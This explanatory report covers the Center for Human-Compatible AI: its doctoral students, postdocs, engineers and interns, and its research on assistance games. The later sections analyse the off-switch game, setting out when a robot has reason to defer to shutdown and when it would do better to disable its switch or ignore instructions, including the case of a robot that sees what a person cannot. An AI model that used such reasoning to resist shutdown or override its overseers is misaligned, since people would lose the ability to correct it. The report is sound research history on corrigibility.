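| Sam Toyer | 2018 | Australian National University; research on vision and planning | Russell |
| Arnaud Fickinger | 2019 | École Polytechnique, applied mathematics, computer science and AI | Russell |
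| Rachel Freedman | 2019 | Duke, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy | Russell |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019 | — | Abbeel, Darrell |
| Micah Carroll | 2020 | Berkeley, statistics | Dragan, Russell |
| Alex Gunning | 2020 | — | Russell or Dragan |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | 2020 | Maryland, computer science and mathematics | Russell or Dragan |
| Alyssa Li Dayan | 2020 | MIT, mathematics with computer science | Russell |
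| Jessy Lin | 2020 | MIT, computer science, electrical engineering and philosophy | Russell or Dragan |
| Yuxi Liu | 2020 | Australian National University, mathematics and theoretical physics | Russell or Dragan |
| Niklas Lauffer | 2021 | Texas at Austin, computer science and mathematics | Russell, Seshia |
| Anand Siththaranjan | 2021 | Berkeley; research on robotics, machine learning and control | Russell, Tomlin |
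| Hanlin Zhu | 2021 | Tsinghua, Yao Class (an elite computer science program) | Jiao, Russell |
| Lawrence Chan | — | Pennsylvania, computer science, logic and economics | Dragan, Russell |
| Scott Emmons | — | — | Russell |
| Daniel Filan | — | — | Russell |

*CHAI PhD Students Accept Positions at MIT, Princeton, and DeepMind* (CHAI, 2020) lists Shah's advisers and announces the next jobs of Shah and two other students. Counting Shah and Li Dayan, Russell advised 14 of the 16 students whose advisers are known with certainty.

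No starting year is available for Filan, Chan or Emmons, but all three had probably begun by fall 2019, because each was working with CHAI by the end of 2020 and none was among the six students who arrived in fall 2020.

### Who is missing from the roster

In September 2020, 22 people on the roster were studying at Berkeley, or 20 without Hadfield-Menell and Shah, who were about to finish. Russell reported roughly 25 that month, so the roster is probably missing three to five people. Founders Pledge estimated 25 to 30, which would make the gap wider.

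Some names have disappeared from CHAI's lists. *Six New PhD Students Join CHAI*, a post from September 2020, included Alex Gunning. CHAI still lists the other five as students but no longer lists Gunning among its students or alumni. Emmons is also easy to miss because CHAI now lists him as an affiliate.

Paria Rashidinejad may also belong on the roster. She was quite possibly a doctoral student when she wrote three papers with Russell that appeared in 2020 and 2021. The roster leaves her out because there is no record of this, and CHAI lists her only as a postdoc, the job she took later.

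CHAI also seems to have counted some papers as its own without listing their first authors as members. Russell's 2020 report includes work by Andreea Bobu and Sid Reddy, each with Dragan as a coauthor, among the center's main results, but neither is among the students and alumni on CHAI's people page. One of Bobu's papers won the best technical paper award at the leading conference on human-robot interaction. Counting everyone in Dragan's and Abbeel's groups who worked on human preferences would make the roster longer and add more roboticists.

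Russell's 2022 report counts eight new graduate students between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, one fewer than the nine on the roster who began in those two autumns. Gunning may have left by then, or Russell may not have thought of Carroll as new, because Carroll had worked at CHAI before starting his doctorate.

### Students who were there before the center

Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Gilbert had all started at Berkeley by 2015. CHAI didn't recruit them to the university, and how far they can be counted as CHAI students varies a good deal.

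Sadigh has the loosest connection to CHAI. She was an undergraduate at Berkeley, stayed for her doctorate, and finished in 2017, less than a year and a half after the center's launch. According to Russell's 2020 report, she was in Sastry's lab and came into contact with CHAI because she wanted to formally include people in her models and started working with Dragan. Russell lists her among students who received significant training from "CHAI or CHAI PIs" (its lead professors), which would cover a student who worked closely with Dragan and had little to do with the center.

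Fisac came to CHAI through *Human-Compatible AI*, a graduate course that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, a few months before the launch. He then became a regular at CHAI's seminar. He was already working on robot safety in an older sense, which mostly means avoiding collisions, and he continued that work alongside CHAI's questions. Russell classed 12 of the 21 papers Fisac wrote between July 2016 and September 2020 as directly related to CHAI's goals, and most of the others as work on more classical notions of safe AI.

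Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley from MIT, where he took a master's degree with the AI researchers Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. CHAI's early profile of him describes his research at Berkeley as having "taken a turn" toward safety. His three advisers were the professors who would run CHAI at Berkeley, so he could pursue the new subject without looking for another group.

Shah came from a more distant field. He started his PhD in 2014 with Ras Bodik, working on program synthesis, which means getting a computer to write a program from a description of what it should do. He became convinced that safe AI was important and joined CHAI in fall 2017, at the start of his fourth year. By then most students have a research area and an adviser who expects results in it. Shah ended up with three new advisers and still finished in 2020, within the six years Berkeley considers normal.

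A student who arrived late, as Shah did, was good value for CHAI. Shah had already spent three years learning to do research, much of it presumably paid for by another group. Three more years would have cost a little over half as much as a full doctorate. But there can't be many such students, because each has to want to start again and find a professor with room and funding.

Gilbert, who began in 2015, had trained in philosophy, sociology and political theory, and his doctorate was in machine ethics and epistemology (the study of knowledge). CHAI's biography of him describes his research but not how he came to join the center. Given his subject, he was less likely than Shah to have had to abandon an earlier line of work, but he would still have had to find computer scientists who wanted to talk to him.

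Dennis, Gates and Kurutach began in 2016, too early to have applied because of CHAI, although they might have come to work with its professors. Including these three, at least eight of the 27 students had chosen Berkeley before CHAI existed.

Dennis also seems to have changed subject after he arrived. CHAI says he worked in theoretical computer science before joining, and lists the field of his doctorate as AI and computational geometry, the study of algorithms for shapes and distances. At CHAI he moved to systems in which several machines learn alongside one another. He probably kept some habits from his earlier work, since he used game theory to look for guarantees about how the machines would behave.

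### Students who arrived with an interest in safety

Filan has the clearest record of safety research from outside CHAI. In 2016 he worked with Tom Everitt, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals. An AI that can edit its code might give itself a goal that is trivial to achieve, which would make it useless or harmful to the people who built it.

They found that the answer depends on how the machine evaluates its future. Suppose a chess program can change its goal from winning to losing. If it judges the result by the goal it would have afterward, it will rate the change highly, because losing is easy. If it predicts how it would play after the change and judges those games by its present goal, it will rate the change poorly, because it would start losing. The machine leaves its goals alone if and only if it evaluates its future the second way.

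This is fairly close to CHAI's own concerns, because it concerns what a capable machine will do when the details of its objective are slightly wrong. Filan was also interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and before he joined CHAI he already thought it mattered that future AI systems behave safely, even if they became much better strategists than people.

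Freedman had worked on ethics before she joined the center. Her website lists her 2017 Duke degree as an interdepartmental one in "Artificial Intelligence Systems", and she also studied at the University of North Carolina and at Oxford. Her undergraduate thesis was about kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors with other patients. An algorithm picks the swaps, so somebody has to decide which patients it should favor when it can't help everyone. Freedman used people's responses to moral dilemmas to identify the principles behind their choices, then adapted the algorithm to follow those principles.

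The resulting paper won an honorable mention for student work at a major AI conference in 2018. Like much of CHAI's research, it starts from human judgments and works back to what a machine should pursue. At Oxford, Freedman had also helped found and run a discussion society on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The society gathered at the Future of Humanity Institute, so she had met people in the field before she applied to Berkeley.

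Milli and Carroll had worked with CHAI before their doctorates. Russell credits the center's courses with interesting Milli in its work. The course must have been the one in spring 2016, since CHAI didn't offer another until fall 2018 and Milli was writing papers with Russell and Dragan by 2017. One of those papers is about whether robots should always obey. Milli began a doctorate at Berkeley later in 2017.

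Carroll earned a statistics degree at Berkeley in 2019. That year he was first author of a paper on how machines can coordinate better with people by learning how people behave, and his co-authors included Shah, Griffiths, Abbeel and Dragan. When he started his doctorate in 2020, his future advisers already knew what he could do. Knowing a student's work beforehand removes much of the risk of choosing someone who does well in exams but turns out to be bad at research.

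Lauffer also seems to have been interested in AI safety before he arrived. CHAI wrote his biography shortly before he started in fall 2021, and it lists AI safety and cooperation between people and machines among his subjects. He came straight from the University of Texas, where he worked in a group on autonomous systems, and had spent time with NASA's planning and scheduling researchers.

It is hard to tell whether most of the others were interested in safety before they arrived. A biography usually describes what a student was doing at the time of writing, often years after arriving. Toyer now works on model safety, but his undergraduate projects were about estimating human poses from video, serving satellite data on the web and speeding up automated planning. He might have wanted to work on safety all along and taken the projects on offer, or he might have become interested in it at Berkeley.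 Liu's introduction in CHAI's 2020 post mentions mathematics, theoretical physics, philosophy, biology and AI, but not safety.

Li Dayan came to CHAI from industry, after graduating from MIT in 2018 and spending a couple of years predicting and simulating traffic for self-driving cars. Such work is a good practical introduction to CHAI's central problem, because a car can misjudge what a pedestrian wants, but there is no record that the job influenced the decision to join CHAI.

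Freedman, Laidlaw and Li Dayan each started their doctorates about two years after finishing their first degrees, and Carroll started after one. Only two students on the roster, Sadigh and Lauffer, clearly went straight from one degree to the other, but most biographies don't give enough dates to check. Four of the ten students who have started since 2021 had been interns at CHAI, so interning there before the doctorate has since become more common.

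### How many arrived each year

Three students on the roster began in 2016, two each in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2019. Filan, Chan and Emmons also began at some point in those four years, bringing the total for the period to 13, or just over three a year. Six more students began in 2020 and three in 2021.

The center took in 22 students over six autumns, or about 3.7 a year. If each stayed for the normal 5.5 to 6 years, that rate would support 20 to 22 students at a time, almost exactly the number on the roster for September 2020. To stay at 25, CHAI would need to add four or five a year. A center this small can therefore shrink noticeably if two professors skip a year of admissions.

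The students who entered in 2016 had varied academic backgrounds. Kurutach had studied mathematics and computer science, Dennis came from theory, and Gates worked on how people infer what others believe and intend. Those who arrived in 2017 and 2018 look more like typical recruits to a machine learning laboratory. Gleave had a research degree from Cambridge's machine learning group, and Toyer had used deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to improve planning.

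Fickinger, Freedman and Watkins arrived in 2019. Fickinger had a background in applied mathematics and a master's degree in AI from France, and Freedman had a background in neuroscience and philosophy. Watkins worked on better ways for people to supervise machines.

The six students who joined in 2020 were the largest group and nearly the most varied. Carroll was a statistician, and Liu had studied physics. Lin had studied computer science and philosophy at MIT and had worked on human-in-the-loop systems at a translation company. Laidlaw and Li Dayan had the more usual background in mathematics and computer science.

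Russell published *Human Compatible*, his book for general readers about controlling AI, in October 2019, when people were preparing applications for fall 2020, and it may have contributed to that fall's record intake. But Russell wrote in 2020 that he wanted a modest expansion in the number of doctoral students, and only three started the following year, so the record intake is weak evidence of lasting growth in either demand from applicants or the number of places.

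Unlike in earlier groups, all three students who came in 2021 were advised by both Russell and a Berkeley professor from outside CHAI. Siththaranjan also worked with Claire Tomlin, whose field is control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Zhu's other adviser was Jiantao Jiao, and Zhu was interested in the theory of reinforcement learning. Lauffer also worked with Sanjit Seshia and used formal methods, ways of proving that a system meets its specification.

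Because these students were shared, another professor had a say in choosing them. An applicant who cared about safety but had nothing to offer Tomlin, Jiao or Seshia might have found it harder to get in that year.

### Mathematics more than psychology

Twelve of the 27 students have a clear record of what they studied before Berkeley. Nine of those 12, all except Gilbert, Carroll and Liu, studied computer science, five of them together with mathematics. Gilbert, Freedman and Lin studied philosophy, one student studied physics, and Chan studied economics as well as computer science and logic. At Pennsylvania, Chan also worked with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on using machine learning to make predictions.

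The previous universities of 17 students are on record. Four came from MIT, three from Berkeley, two from the Australian National University and one each from eight others. Five of the 17 had studied outside the United States. Berkeley's computer science department is very selective, and this looks like a typical list for a strong research group there. CHAI's unusual subject doesn't seem to have attracted students from less typical universities.

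At least ten of the 27 CHAI students had studied AI or done research in it before their doctorates, and almost all of them went on to doctorates in it. Readers might also expect students from cognitive science, the study of how minds work, because two of the center's nine investigators were psychologists and Founders Pledge lists psychology alongside computer science in its description of CHAI's research.

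At most one of the 27 doctorates was in cognitive science or psychology. Gates's degree was in neuroscience, with a focus on computational cognitive science, which uses mathematical models to explain how people think. It counts only under a broad definition of cognitive science.

Three more students had some earlier training in neuroscience or cognitive science. Freedman's degree included neuroscience, Li Dayan had done undergraduate research in neuroscience and computational cognitive science, and Lin had worked on AI inspired by human thinking with MIT's Computational Cognitive Science Group. All three came in 2019 or 2020 for doctorates in AI. They bring the total to four, or about 15% of the roster.

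The main reason is probably that a student needs an adviser in the right department. Griffiths and Lombrozo had moved to Princeton. Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, is a CHAI affiliate, but no student on the roster names her or Lombrozo as an adviser. After 2020, someone who wanted a psychology doctorate at CHAI would have had no investigator at Berkeley to supervise it.

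The roster may also undercount the psychologists somewhat. The appendix to Russell's 2020 report includes a paper on moral reasoning by Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Griffiths, but CHAI lists neither Agrawal nor Peterson among its students or alumni. If they were doctoral students in Griffiths's group, then CHAI counted that group's papers without listing all its members, much as it did with Dragan's group.

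## Why were there so few postdocs, and who else did the research?

Karthika Mohan is the only postdoc who definitely worked at CHAI between 2016 and 2021. According to CHAI, she arrived in 2017, had Russell as her mentor and stayed for four years. She specialized in causal inference, the problem of working out from data what causes what, and had done her doctorate at UCLA under Judea Pearl, a pioneer in the field. She counts AI safety among her interests, but CHAI was evidently willing to hire someone known for other work. In September 2021, CHAI announced that she would become an assistant professor at Oregon State University.

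She may have had a few fellow postdocs. In 2020 Russell counted around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, which leaves about five who weren't doctoral students. But they may not all have been postdocs. The five could have been Mohan, the research scientist Andrew Critch, the engineers Cody Wild and Steven Wang, and one master's student.

It is unclear whether Justin Svegliato joined CHAI by the end of 2021. He took his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and works on making autonomous systems comply with a chosen ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's. CHAI now calls him a research scientist and gives no starting date. Russell's May 2023 progress report lists his papers under research fellows, CHAI's usual name for its postdocs, so he was at the center by then.

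CHAI now lists Paria Rashidinejad only as a postdoc, but in the same report Russell names her and Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist, among four CHAI students who had recently finished doctorates. Both had written papers with CHAI professors by 2020, so both very probably belong on the roster of doctoral students. Adding them would raise the roster from 27 to 29 and account for two of the three to five people who seemed to be missing.

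### Possible reasons

Neither Russell nor CHAI appears to have explained why there were so few postdocs, so any explanation is an inference. Russell wanted some in 2016, but by 2020 they were less prominent in his thinking. His report that year included plans to train modestly more doctoral students and interns, but those plans did not mention postdocs.

Cost is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which funds postdocs working on existential risks from AI, gives a fair idea of what a postdoc costs. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) puts its stipend at $80,000 a year for someone at an American university, plus up to $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. That isn't much more than the $75,695 in the offer letter for a nonresident doctoral student, and the postdoc has no classes. The commitment is also shorter,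 since two years of the stipend come to $160,000, compared with about $416,000 for a whole doctorate.

Teaching posts and fellowships often helped to pay for doctoral students, but a postdoc without a fellowship would have cost the center a full salary every year. Four such postdocs at $80,000 each would have used more than a quarter of the founding grant's average yearly funding, before benefits and overhead.

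There were also few people to hire, because hardly anyone was finishing a doctorate in AI safety. CHAI could recruit from neighboring fields, as it did with Mohan, and it still accepts candidates from statistics, mathematics and theoretical economics as well as computer science. But candidates from other fields were probably reluctant to change subjects, because a postdoc who hopes to become a professor has two or three years to build a record that hiring committees will respect.

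Suitable postdoc candidates could take years to appear, as Erdem Biyik's career shows. Dorsa Sadigh, a CHAI student, finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and became a professor at Stanford. Biyik completed his doctorate with her in 2022, then came to CHAI as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan. He stayed about a year, then became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California.

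Companies may also have outbid Berkeley, since they were recruiting the same people and the university paid its postdocs on ordinary academic scales. Alex Turner, a research fellow from 2022 to 2023, left for Google DeepMind, but there is no record that he went for the money, and the work there may have suited him better.

The timing suggests that the main causes were a lack of money and advertising. CHAI's income from its main donor roughly doubled when the donor renewed its funding in January 2021, and Russell advertised the center's new fellowship that year. Before then, a person finishing a doctorate in another city had no obvious post to apply for. Postdocs began arriving in larger numbers soon afterward, but the supply of candidates was also improving, so its effect is hard to separate from that of money and advertising.

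Russell reports that CHAI added three postdocs, four affiliates and two graduate students in the year to May 2023. He doesn't name the postdocs, but Turner, Biyik and Nisan Stiennon could be the three. Stiennon was the first to hold the Buterin postdoctoral fellowship, so CHAI didn't have to fund his stipend. He worked on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a machine to have beliefs and goals.

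The number of graduate students is questionable. CHAI's people page lists four who began in fall 2022: Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Jakub Grudzien Kuba and Shreyas Kapur. Russell advises Jenner and Treutlein, and Abbeel advises Kuba, so Russell may have counted only his own students. If the true number was four, students still outnumbered postdocs among the new arrivals, but by a much smaller margin than in fall 2020, when six students came.

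CHAI now lists seven research fellows, including Ben Plaut from Stanford, Cameron Allen from Brown and Michael Cohen from Oxford. Brian Judge, a political scientist, studies the governance of AI.

The earlier shortage of postdocs mattered because they can do some of the supervision that professors have no time for. Under CHAI's current terms, a fellow may lead projects with doctoral students, advise junior researchers and teach. Svegliato worked with at least five interns. In the first five years, doctoral students did most of that work.

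### Andrew Critch

Critch was the exception, a researcher with a doctorate who was neither a professor nor a short-term postdoc. He had studied mathematics at Berkeley, where he applied algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) to machine learning models. He then worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital and as a research fellow at MIRI. According to CHAI, universities had offered him positions in mathematics, mathematical biosciences and philosophy.

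In fall 2018 Critch and Russell taught a graduate course, *Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence*. Russell lists four people who advised CHAI's students and interns: himself, Dragan, Abbeel and Critch. But under Berkeley's rules on advisers, Critch's post didn't create any new places for doctoral students.

Critch also brought a proof he had begun at MIRI. Researchers there had conjectured that two programs with limited computing power could cooperate if each could inspect the other, but they had struggled to make the argument rigorous enough for academic referees. Critch got the proof through peer review while at CHAI. That mattered more to CHAI than to MIRI, a nonprofit research institute, because CHAI was a university center that wanted other computer scientists to take safety seriously.

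CHAI describes Critch as a supporter of BERI, which hired people for the center, and of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the center's smaller donors. These ties put him in a better position than most staff scientists to find outside help. He now works at CHAI part-time and spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI.

### The engineers

Cody Wild and Steven Wang were both research engineers from 2018 to 2021, and they had very different backgrounds. Wild had a degree in statistical economics from Tulane and a master's in analytics from the University of San Francisco. She worked as a data scientist at LendUp, then joined an applied research team at Sophos, a security company, where she built deep learning models to detect viruses and other malicious files. That work was useful preparation for a group that studied how machine learning systems fail, and she coauthored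 its best-known paper on attacking game-playing systems.

Wang became interested in AI safety after reading the career guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their work. As a Berkeley undergraduate, he worked with Dragan and Jaime Fernández Fisac on predicting what people will do. As a CHAI intern, he worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on extending the 2017 paper about objectives that designers write down. CHAI had therefore seen him do research before it hired him as an engineer.

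It isn't certain who employed Wild and Wang. CHAI says that BERI employs Russell's executive assistant, J.P. Gonzales, but says nothing similar about either engineer. The 2019 grants from Open Philanthropy make BERI the likelier employer, at least from that year, since no other engineers at CHAI are on record for the period. Both had started earlier, but BERI could have paid them from its 2017 money, which Open Philanthropy had thought might fund research engineers.

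CHAI had only two engineers for roughly 25 doctoral students, so the students must have written most of their own code, as they do in most university groups. Both engineers left, and CHAI announced their departures together. Wild went to Google Research, and Wang began a master's degree in computer science at ETH Zurich, which he finished in 2023.

A university group has trouble competing with Google for experienced engineers, but Wang left for a different reason. An engineer who wants to lead research usually needs more degrees, so a post at CHAI could be a stepping stone. Wang very probably kept up the work after leaving, since a Steven H. Wang co-wrote a 2022 paper with Adam Gleave, Sam Toyer and Scott Emmons on *imitation*, a library of reliable code for machines that learn by copying. Maintaining such a library is the sort of job that BERI had argued young academics have little reason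 to do.

CHAI has since found at least one engineer with much more experience. Ian Baker had led software teams for over two decades and built recommender systems at Dropbox. He works with Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist who studies how software chooses the news people see.

### The interns

Interns came for a few months at a time. CHAI and MIRI recruited together for what they called a new and somewhat experimental summer program, almost certainly the one that brought in CHAI's first interns in 2017. Applicants had to send a technical writing sample and a one- or two-page research proposal aimed at a particular adviser's interests. The advisers at CHAI were Critch and two doctoral students, Hadfield-Menell and Daniel Filan. They offered research guidance but did not plan to teach the background, so interns needed to know enough to begin. Most were expected to stay about twelve weeks,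 with basic living expenses paid.

CHAI later loosened its internship requirements somewhat. In an undated announcement, it asks for a background in mathematics and computer science and prefers but does not require research experience in machine learning. Interns work with a mentor on a project that may become a workshop or conference paper, and they attend the center's seminars and annual workshop. In a still later call, *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13*, CHAI promises interns three to four months on their own project with a doctoral student or postdoc as mentor.

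Doctoral students also helped choose the interns, though they had no say in which new doctoral students Berkeley admitted. According to Russell, mentors consistently found that mentoring improved their management skills and advanced their own research.

Founders Pledge said CHAI usually had around seven interns a year, some of whom worked in technical jobs and wanted to move into AI safety. That is consistent with CHAI's list of 60 former interns over roughly eight years, although the list is incomplete (Wang isn't on it). Seven interns working three or four months each provide about as much labor as two full-time researchers, and they spend much of that time learning the subject.

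In their biographies, 39 of those 60 people mention working with one of CHAI's doctoral students. Gleave worked with nine interns and Emmons with seven. Chris Cundy, who worked with Russell as well as Filan, is a rare case of an intern who mentions working with one of the center's lead professors. An applicant's chance of finding a place must therefore have depended a good deal on the few students who had the time and wanted to mentor.

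Some interns later became mentors. Joar Skalse worked with Gleave on the theory of how machines learn what to value, and in 2021 the two of them took on another intern, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. Their summer project led to a paper that the three wrote with other researchers and published at a leading machine learning conference in 2023.

Ten of the 60 had studied at Cambridge, as many as had studied at Berkeley. Personal contacts probably help explain this surprising number from a university 5,000 miles away. In an appeal on the discussion site LessWrong, CHAI's assistant director said that the center relied on word of mouth (martinfukui, 2019, *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*). Cambridge also had student groups concerned with the long-term future, and Beth Barnes, one of the first interns, had cofounded one.

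Barnes came in 2017 with a computer science degree. She wrote code and proved results for algorithms that infer what people want from their behavior or from the objectives they write down. According to an old CHAI biography, she worked as assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist and then as a researcher at OpenAI. Matthew Rahtz, an intern in 2018, became a research engineer at DeepMind. Turner first came as an intern while a doctoral student at Oregon State and returned as a research fellow.

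CHAI has kept the biographies that most of the others supplied at the time, so those biographies are not a reliable source on their later jobs.

### From intern to doctoral student

No student on the roster who began by 2021 is recorded as a former intern. The closest case is Micah Carroll, who CHAI says "has worked" at the center, without specifying his role. Four students who began after 2021 had definitely been interns.

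| Student | Began doctorate | Earlier studies and work | Project as an intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Jenner | 2022 | Physics at Heidelberg; master's in AI at Amsterdam | Making learned objectives easier to interpret, with Gleave |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | Mathematics and computer science in Berlin, Oxford and Toronto | Whether exchanging messages helps machines cooperate with unfamiliar partners, with Michael Dennis and Jakob Foerster |
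| Michelle Li | 2024 | Mathematics and computer science at MIT; two years at Waymo, a self-driving car company | — |
| Julian Yocum | 2024 | Physics and AI at MIT | Negotiation between AI systems in the game *Minecraft*, with Svegliato and Hadfield-Menell |

The delay arose because many interns still had a degree to finish and Berkeley admits doctoral students only once a year. Jenner was partway through his master's when he came to work with Gleave, and Treutlein was about to start one in Toronto. Even an intern from the first cohort who applied immediately could not have started a doctorate at Berkeley before 2018.

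An internship let students find out whether they enjoyed the work before committing to a doctorate. A former intern could also apply to Berkeley with a research project done there and, presumably, a reference from someone the professors knew. Soon after his own internship, Jenner was a doctoral student, and he and Emmons mentored an intern, Leon Lang, who had also studied mathematics and AI.

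## What research did this mix of people produce?

Doctoral students were first authors on CHAI's best-known papers, and in computer science the first author usually does most of the work. Their collaborators varied by subject. Professors helped with the mathematics of AI off switches, a psychologist with models of how people behave, and an engineer with experiments on machine learning systems.

### Assistance games and the off switch

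In an assistance game, the person and the machine share one reward. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want, revises those probabilities as it watches the person act, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward for the person. If one possibility reaches probability 1, the result is an ordinary AI problem with a known objective. This fits Russell's claim that the new model is strictly more general than the old one.

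In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a machine's uncertainty about its reward can change how it behaves when a person can switch it off, because pressing the switch reveals something about what the person wants. A machine that can't learn anything more about its reward may as well average over the possibilities and act as if the average were certain.

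"The Off-Switch Game" reduces the question of whether a robot would let a person switch it off to a single decision. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person. It can act immediately without asking. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −8, with equal chance, and the person knows which.

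| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is worth 5 because the person lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. That is 4 more than acting at once, because waiting removes a 50% chance of losing 8.

The same reasoning works for any belief the robot might have. Write U for the value of the action and Δ for the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice. If the person never errs, then

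Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first quantity is what the robot expects to gain from good outcomes, and the second is what it expects to lose from bad ones. In the example they are 5 and 4, so Δ is 4. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. Even a robot 99% sure the action is worth +10 would gain 0.08 by waiting. This follows from a general result in decision theory that free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

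According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Nate Soares and others had found in 2015 that they could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Unlike an indifferent machine, the robot in the off-switch game has a reason to protect its switch.

### When the person makes mistakes

The result is weaker if the person sometimes chooses wrongly. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 5 − 9e in the example. With a 10% error rate, waiting is worth 4.1, still much more than the 1 the robot gets by acting at once. If the person errs more than about 44% of the time, the robot does better by acting without permission.

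A confident robot has reason to defer only if the person makes far fewer mistakes. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.1 on average, and waiting for an infallible person is worth 9.5. If the person errs just over 4% of the time, the two options are equal. A completely certain robot has reason to defer only to someone who never errs.

Sometimes this is the right behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch it off. But the same mathematics would lead an overconfident machine to treat a competent adult like the toddler.

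Their own model of mistakes is a little more realistic than a fixed error rate, because the person errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action of value U is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

When β is close to zero the person is almost perfectly rational, and when it is very large the person might as well toss a coin. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

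Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C),

where π′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person is discerning. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if something random, such as lightning, overruled it just as often.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with no information about what people want isn't much use to them. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. Companies that compete on usefulness would therefore have a reason to build overconfident machines.

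The game also covers only one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. The result is therefore better read as an account of when a machine has reason to defer than as a design for a machine that will defer.

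One student and three professors could do this work without an engineer because the results are short proofs and simulations of a very simple game. CHAI was one of several funders listed in the acknowledgments, along with Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, another Berkeley center and the National Science Foundation, which provided both a grant and Hadfield-Menell's graduate fellowship.

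### What came of the theory

Smitha Milli led the next paper on the subject, about whether robots should be obedient. Russell summarizes the paper as finding that a robot performs best when it is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. He concludes that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce machines that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

Other researchers soon took up the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it in the standard form for games of incomplete information, where chance first sets the action's value and only the person learns it.

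That assumption has since turned out to be very important. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), by Garber and colleagues including Russell and Scott Emmons, shows that a robot that can see things a person can't may have reason to avoid being switched off, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. An AI system that has read thousands of documents its user hasn't seen is in roughly this position, so in practice such exceptions may be more common than cases where the original rule holds.

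Assistance games also faced the practical objection that they were too hard to solve for anything but toy problems. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues partly answered it in *AssistanceZero* (2025) by training an assistant to help people build structures in *Minecraft* without being told what the people were building. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish. The theory had by then produced a working system, though building in *Minecraft* is still far from the decisions that worried Russell.

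CHAI's research scientist, Andrew Critch, worked on theory involving more than one person. With Russell and Nishant Desai, he studied a machine that serves two owners who disagree about the facts. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that, if people have the same beliefs, a group decision that respects their preferences should maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The three found that when the owners' beliefs differ, the weights have to shift toward whichever owner predicts better.

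Suppose a machine has two owners and starts by giving their wishes equal weight. One owner thinks there is a 90% chance of rain, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. If it rains, the machine should then give the first owner's wishes nine times as much weight as the second's. Both owners could accept this arrangement in advance because each expects to be right. Russell hoped such agreements would make it easier to share control of a powerful system instead of racing to build a rival.

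Critch also worked with David Krueger, who was not on CHAI's staff, to write a long survey relating 29 areas of AI research to existential risk. The project suited a staff scientist better than a doctoral student, who needs results for a thesis.

### Modeling people as teachers

The off-switch game models a person as someone who makes the right choice, apart from some random error. Psychologists have more detailed accounts of how people behave. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), by Jaime Fernández Fisac, Vael Gates and eight others, develops a more realistic assistance game, which models the person as a teacher.

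An example shows why this helps. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to a person making a salad, which needs lettuce and tomato, or a soup, which needs only tomato. The person picks up a tomato. If the robot's model is that salad makers pick their first ingredient at random, it will put the chance of soup at two in three.

A salad maker who wants to be understood tends to pick the lettuce, because it reveals the plan. If salad makers choose each ingredient in proportion to how strongly it would point the robot toward salad, they pick lettuce three times in four. If a robot expects this and sees the person pick the tomato, it puts the chance of soup at four in five. Each further round of this reasoning makes the robot more certain, so the person and the robot can understand each other without having agreed on a code.

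The paper's references suggest where these ideas came from. They include a 2014 account of teaching by example that Tom Griffiths wrote with Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman, and Anca Dragan's work from the same year on robots that plan their movements around what an observer will infer. They also include Dylan Hadfield-Menell's original paper on assistance games. Griffiths, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell all co-wrote the new paper, which won a second-place "Blue Sky Ideas" award at a robotics symposium.

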